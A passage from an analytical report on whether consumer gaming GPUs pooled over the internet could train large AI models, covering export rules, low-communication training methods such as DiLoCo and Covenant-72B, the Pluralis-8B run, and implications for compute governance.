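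China's own government has also made one of those cards harder to get. According to Peddie's *Second best not good enough says China*, Nvidia designed the RTX 5090 D v2 for the Chinese market and cut its memory from 32 to 24 gigabytes to satisfy American rules. Peddie and Trivium China's *Beijing reportedly bans imports of some gaming chips* (2026) both report that Chinese customs barred the card in May 2026. The ban covers only this model, but it fits IAPS's expectation that Chinese demand for gaming cards would depend largely on the supply of Chinese AI chips.

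The newest American rule, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November 2026. It formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule and requires licences for AI chips bound for data centres, anywhere in the world, that supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. Its summary mentions no change to the treatment of consumer chips. The threshold is a combined score of 12 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That is equivalent to about 760 H100s or 2,270 RTX 4090s. The rule applies to nearly everything in the controlled category, apparently including the fastest gaming cards. But gaming cards that score just under 4,800 are outside that category, so a data centre could apparently install any number of them without reaching the threshold.

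## Could consumer GPUs be pooled over the internet?

Gaming cards that stay in their owners' homes would be much harder for a government to find than a warehouse full of them, but they would have to communicate over home internet connections.

Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates how much this would slow the training of DeepSeek-V3, with its 671 billion parameters. A typical home connection uploads about 60 megabits per second. In ordinary data parallelism, each machine sends its updates and receives the combined ones after every batch of training data. At 32 bits per parameter, one exchange takes

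2 × 671 × 10⁹ × 32 bits ÷ (60 × 10⁶ bits per second) ≈ 7.2 × 10⁵ seconds,

or about eight days. DeepSeek-V3 trained on about 235,000 batches, so the exchanges would take roughly 5,000 years. To finish each one within ten minutes, the model could have only about 600 million parameters.

### Sending less data, less often

Low-communication training methods let machines train a model together while exchanging much less data. In DiLoCo, which Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2023, each machine trains its own copy of the model on many batches before exchanging data with the others. The machines then combine their changes and continue from the same updated model. They can process as many as 500 batches between exchanges with only a small loss of quality, which would cut the 5,000 years to ten.

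The loss grows with the number of copies. According to Epoch AI, going from one copy to eight does as much harm as dividing the training compute by 1.5. If every further eightfold increase costs the same again, 10,000 copies would need

1.5^(log₈ 10,000) ≈ 1.5^4.4 ≈ 6

times as much compute as a single data centre for the same result. That is a long way to extrapolate from eight copies, but it suggests that a pool of many small machines pays a higher price than a pool of a few large ones.

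Developers can also compress each exchange. Sending 4-bit numbers instead of 32-bit ones would cut the ten years to about fifteen months. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) went further in *Covenant-72B* by leaving out most of the changes. They divided the model into blocks of 4,096 parameters and sent only the 64 largest changes in each block, using 2 bits for the size of each change and 12 for its position. That makes 64 × 14 = 896 bits per block, compared with 131,072 uncompressed, a 146-fold reduction. Each participant kept a record of what it had left out and added it to later rounds, so most of that information was delayed rather than lost. The machines computed for 20 minutes between exchanges, and each exchange took about 70 seconds.

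Compression lowers the quality of the updates, but the effect seems modest. The start-up Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model, using 8-bit updates exchanged every 100 batches. Epoch AI found that the model performed about as well as a conventionally trained one from the same period that used similar compute.

None of this makes the model smaller, so every participant still needs room for a complete copy. For a 72-billion-parameter model, that copy would fill the memory of 48 RTX 4090s. Lidin and colleagues therefore expected each participant to supply at least eight B200s, which Cruz, in *Orion-100B*, prices at about $50 an hour. Anyone could join Covenant-72B without asking permission, but hardly anyone with a gaming computer had the hardware to do so.

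### Splitting the model

A single gaming card can help train a large model only if the model is split so that each machine holds a few layers and passes its activations to the next. The machines then have to communicate for every passage of text.

*Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company Pluralis pooled consumer GPUs over the internet for an 8.6-billion-parameter model, Pluralis-8B. For a passage of 4,096 tokens, each group of layers produced 4,096 × 5,120 numbers, or 671 megabits. Sending them over a 200-megabit-per-second connection would take more than three seconds, while a typical machine needed only about 0.3 seconds for its calculations.

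Pluralis redesigned the model so that the part of the activations that changes from layer to layer always lies in a subspace of about 51 dimensions. A machine then sends 51 numbers per token instead of 5,120, and the next machine can reconstruct the full activations exactly. Transfer time falls to about 0.03 seconds.

The reconstruction loses nothing, but the constraint limits what the model can learn. Pluralis-8B has 8.6 billion trainable parameters, whereas an unconstrained version would have about 12 billion. Avraham and colleagues found no harm from this in tests on a model with about a billion parameters. The full-size run doesn't show whether the same is true at 8.6 billion, because the data-centre run it was compared with had the same constraint. The pooled run learned slightly less well, but that difference reflects only the unreliability of the pool.

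A slow connection matters less for bigger models. Doubling a model's width doubles the data that passes between machines but quadruples the computation, so each card spends longer computing for every bit it sends. However, a gaming card has enough memory for only a few very wide layers, so a bigger model needs a longer chain of machines, and each link adds a delay.

### Which runs used consumer GPUs?

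Most of the large internet runs used data-centre GPUs. The compute figures below are calculated from the roughly six operations per parameter that training takes for each token, except for Pluralis-8B, whose total compute Avraham and colleagues measured.

| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | Up to 112 H100s |
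| Consilience 40B (2025) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | Machines of approved participants |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | Up to 20 participants at a time, with at least eight B200s each |
| Orion-100B (2026) | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 7 × 10²⁰ | 48 A100s |
| Pluralis-8B (2026) | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 3.1 × 10²² | About 100 machines at a time, many with gaming cards |
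| Pluralis-13B (2026) | 13 billion | 62 billion | 5 × 10²¹ | Home GPUs and cloud machines |

Covenant-72B is the strongest of these models for which Lidin and colleagues give test results. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, it scored 67.1%, slightly more than Llama-2-70B, which Meta released in 2023 and trained on nearly twice as many tokens. Consilience scored 24.2%, about what guessing would achieve. In *ImportAI 449*, Clark describes Covenant-72B as a model people would have been pleased with in 2023 or 2024.

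Orion-100B has more parameters but was only a two-day test. Its cards sat in five American data centres and trained about 65% as fast as they would have in one place. A model of that size needs about 2 trillion tokens by a common rule of thumb, which would take seven years at Orion's 9,000 tokens per second.

The best evidence about consumer GPUs comes from Pluralis. It had trained a 7.5-billion-parameter model through a volunteer network by the end of 2025, and it ran Pluralis-8B for 40 days in May and June 2026. In all, 330 outside machines took part, with about 60 connected at any time. Of these machines, 55% had RTX 4090s or 5090s, 22% had the L40S, a data-centre GPU, and the rest had workstation cards.

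Many of these machines were probably not home computers. Half had more than 504 gigabytes of main memory, whereas a gaming computer might have 32 or 64. Pluralis' *What is Agora?* says that its runs combine home GPUs with machines from cloud companies and GPU rental marketplaces.

Pluralis also supplied much of the computing power itself. It kept the first and last groups of layers on its own machines, and those machines alone provided 30% of the pool's speed. It also ran four machines in each of the five groups in between. Early in the run, Pluralis' public dashboard showed the company providing 92% of the computing power.

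The pool's combined peak speed was about 40,000 trillion operations per second, equal to that of 40 H100s. It used 24% of that for training. For each unit of peak speed, it processed 63% as many tokens as a group of H100s in a data centre would have. That is impressive for machines that kept joining and leaving, but at that pace training GPT-4 would take about 70 years.

### How large could a pool become?

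In December 2025, Epoch AI found that the largest decentralised training runs had used about 1,000 times less compute than leading models such as xAI's Grok 4. Their compute had grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, while that of the largest conventional runs had grown fivefold a year. If both trends held, the gap would close in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts they will hold that long and thinks parity is unlikely this decade.

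The 2026 runs support that doubt. Another year of twentyfold growth would have produced a run of about 10²⁵ FLOP, but Covenant-72B used about a twentieth of that.

Epoch AI's main concern is how much hardware these projects can attract. For comparison it takes Folding@home, a volunteer network that simulates how proteins move and the largest project of its kind so far. At its peak the network reached 2.43 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. Kept up for 100 days, that would give

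2.43 × 10¹⁸ × 100 × 86,400 ≈ 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP,

about the same as the estimate for GPT-4.

A training run would get less out of the same machines because they would have to wait for one another's results. Folding@home gives each computer a job it can finish alone, so a slow connection hardly matters. Kryś and colleagues warn against converting Folding@home's speed directly into training compute for this reason. If a pool used 24% of its nominal speed, as Pluralis-8B did, the total would be about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, before counting any loss of quality from synchronizing many copies of the model. The calculation also assumes that volunteers would stay at peak numbers for more than three months.

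Newer cards would make up for a lot of this. Folding@home had about 280,000 GPUs at its peak, and most were far slower at AI work than today's. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), 100 high-end gaming GPUs have the same computing power as 33 H100s. On that basis, 280,000 of them would match about 92,000 H100s, and running them for 100 days at 24% of peak speed would provide about 1.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Even after the sixfold penalty for 10,000 copies, that would equal about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a data centre, which is more than GPT-4 needed.

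There are probably enough gaming cards in the world for a run of that size, but it is much less clear that anyone could recruit them. Over 40 days, 612 different internet addresses asked to join Pluralis-8B, and 280,000 is more than 450 times that number. Pluralis turned most of them away because the run was full. It also chose not to add machines to the slowest part of its pool, because additional copies might have drifted apart.

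More people might contribute their GPUs if they were paid. The equipment behind Bitcoin is worth about $30 billion, and Epoch AI estimates that the same money spent on AI hardware could support a training run of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Bitcoin's specialised machines can't train AI models, so the comparison shows only how much investment a decentralised network can attract by paying participants. Covenant-72B rewarded its contributors through a blockchain but averaged only about 17 participants per round.

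Nobody seems to have published the precise estimate of pooled consumer GPUs that Kryś and colleagues wanted. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* puts the world's stock at more than 15 million H100-equivalents, but it counts AI accelerators, which are mostly in data centres. An estimate for consumer GPUs would have to cover how many have enough memory, how many owners would lend them and for how long, and how good their internet connections are. Poor connections could rule out many homes. Avraham and colleagues calculated that a Pluralis-8B machine might need to send and receive 113 to 186 megabits per second, two to three times Epoch AI's figure for a typical home upload speed.

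### Would governments lose track of training?

Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* reports that Heim and a fellow researcher, Konstantin Pilz, consider such fears overstated. Only about a dozen companies own enough computing power to train a leading model, even when they spread it over several sites. Governments could track those companies' chip purchases, and cloud companies already know which customers rent large amounts of computing power.

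This is convincing for distributed training by large companies. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a 10-gigawatt run spread over a dozen sites, each still enormous. Purchase records are less help with hundreds of thousands of people who already own graphics cards. Here Transformer relies on Ege Erdil, then at Epoch AI, who said that the internet was too slow and unreliable to train a leading model on ordinary computers. Epoch AI was later more optimistic about the internet, but its doubts about recruiting GPU owners lead to much the same conclusion for this decade.

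Kryś and colleagues are more worried. They expect decentralised training to make large runs harder to detect and stop, because a network with no central operator has nobody for a government to give orders to. No project had reached that point in 2025, and the main runs of 2026 still depended on companies that a government could contact. Pluralis checked every machine that joined Pluralis-8B and could refuse to renew its credentials. It could also have ended the run by switching off its own machines, which held the model's first and last layers. Covenant-72B's participants exchanged their updates through Cloudflare's storage service.

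Kryś and colleagues still see value in export controls, because low-communication training reduces how much data machines exchange but not how many operations they perform. Large companies can also adopt any method that works, and they have far more chips. Prime Intellect trained its later model INTELLECT-3 in a centralised setting, which fits this view.

Reinforcement learning could make pooled consumer GPUs a greater concern. The model attempts many tasks and learns from automatic scores. Producing the attempts takes most of the computing, and machines can do it separately, using a slightly outdated copy of the model. For INTELLECT-2, Prime Intellect used more than 800 machines to improve an existing 32-billion-parameter model, and the machines that produced attempts did four times as much computing as those that updated it. Pluralis' *RL Post-Training on Macs* describes a similar division,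 with unconnected Macs making the attempts and a data-centre GPU doing the updates. The results are unproven, since one later evaluation found that INTELLECT-2 seemed to perform worse than the model it started from. The method also requires a starting model that someone has already trained.

Regulators could respond by monitoring smaller groups of chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that 20 data centres with 5,000 H100s each could together carry out a training run that needs 100,000, so sites of that size would need monitoring too. Lowering the threshold further brings it closer to ordinary people's property. To verify what happens on a few dozen AI chips, inspectors would also have to be sure nobody had secretly assembled 100 gaming cards. Rahman (2026) argues in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* that rules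 must be designed to catch illicit distributed training, and recommends whistleblowing, chip tracking, forensic accounting, and memory and compute thresholds for clusters.

### The frontier or a fixed level of capability

Heim and Pilz are discussing frontier models, the most capable of the day. Pooled gaming cards are a minor concern for a government that wants to know who is building those models, because the pools are far behind the frontier and the frontier keeps advancing.

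A government might instead want to keep a particular capability out of general reach, such as serious help with building a biological weapon. The compute needed to reach a fixed capability falls as training becomes more efficient. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that the compute needed to train a language model to a given level halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months.

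GPT-4 came out in March 2023 and used about 42 times as much compute as Covenant-72B. If the compute needed to match a given model halves every eight months, a run the size of Covenant-72B would be enough for a model of GPT-4's standard after 5.4 halvings, in about October 2026. A run the size of Pluralis-8B would be enough around the middle of 2029, even if consumer pools never grew.

These dates are probably too early for the pools. Covenant-72B came out only a few months before October 2026 and matched a weaker model from 2023. Small projects also don't automatically get the best data and methods. But a delay of a few years wouldn't change the trend. Epoch AI concludes that decentralised projects limit which models a government can regulate through large data centres, and models below that limit will become more capable every year.

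Few people now have a reason to train models on pooled consumer GPUs, because companies release the parameters of much better models for free than any a pool has trained. Kryś and colleagues think decentralised training would matter most if those companies stopped releasing them.
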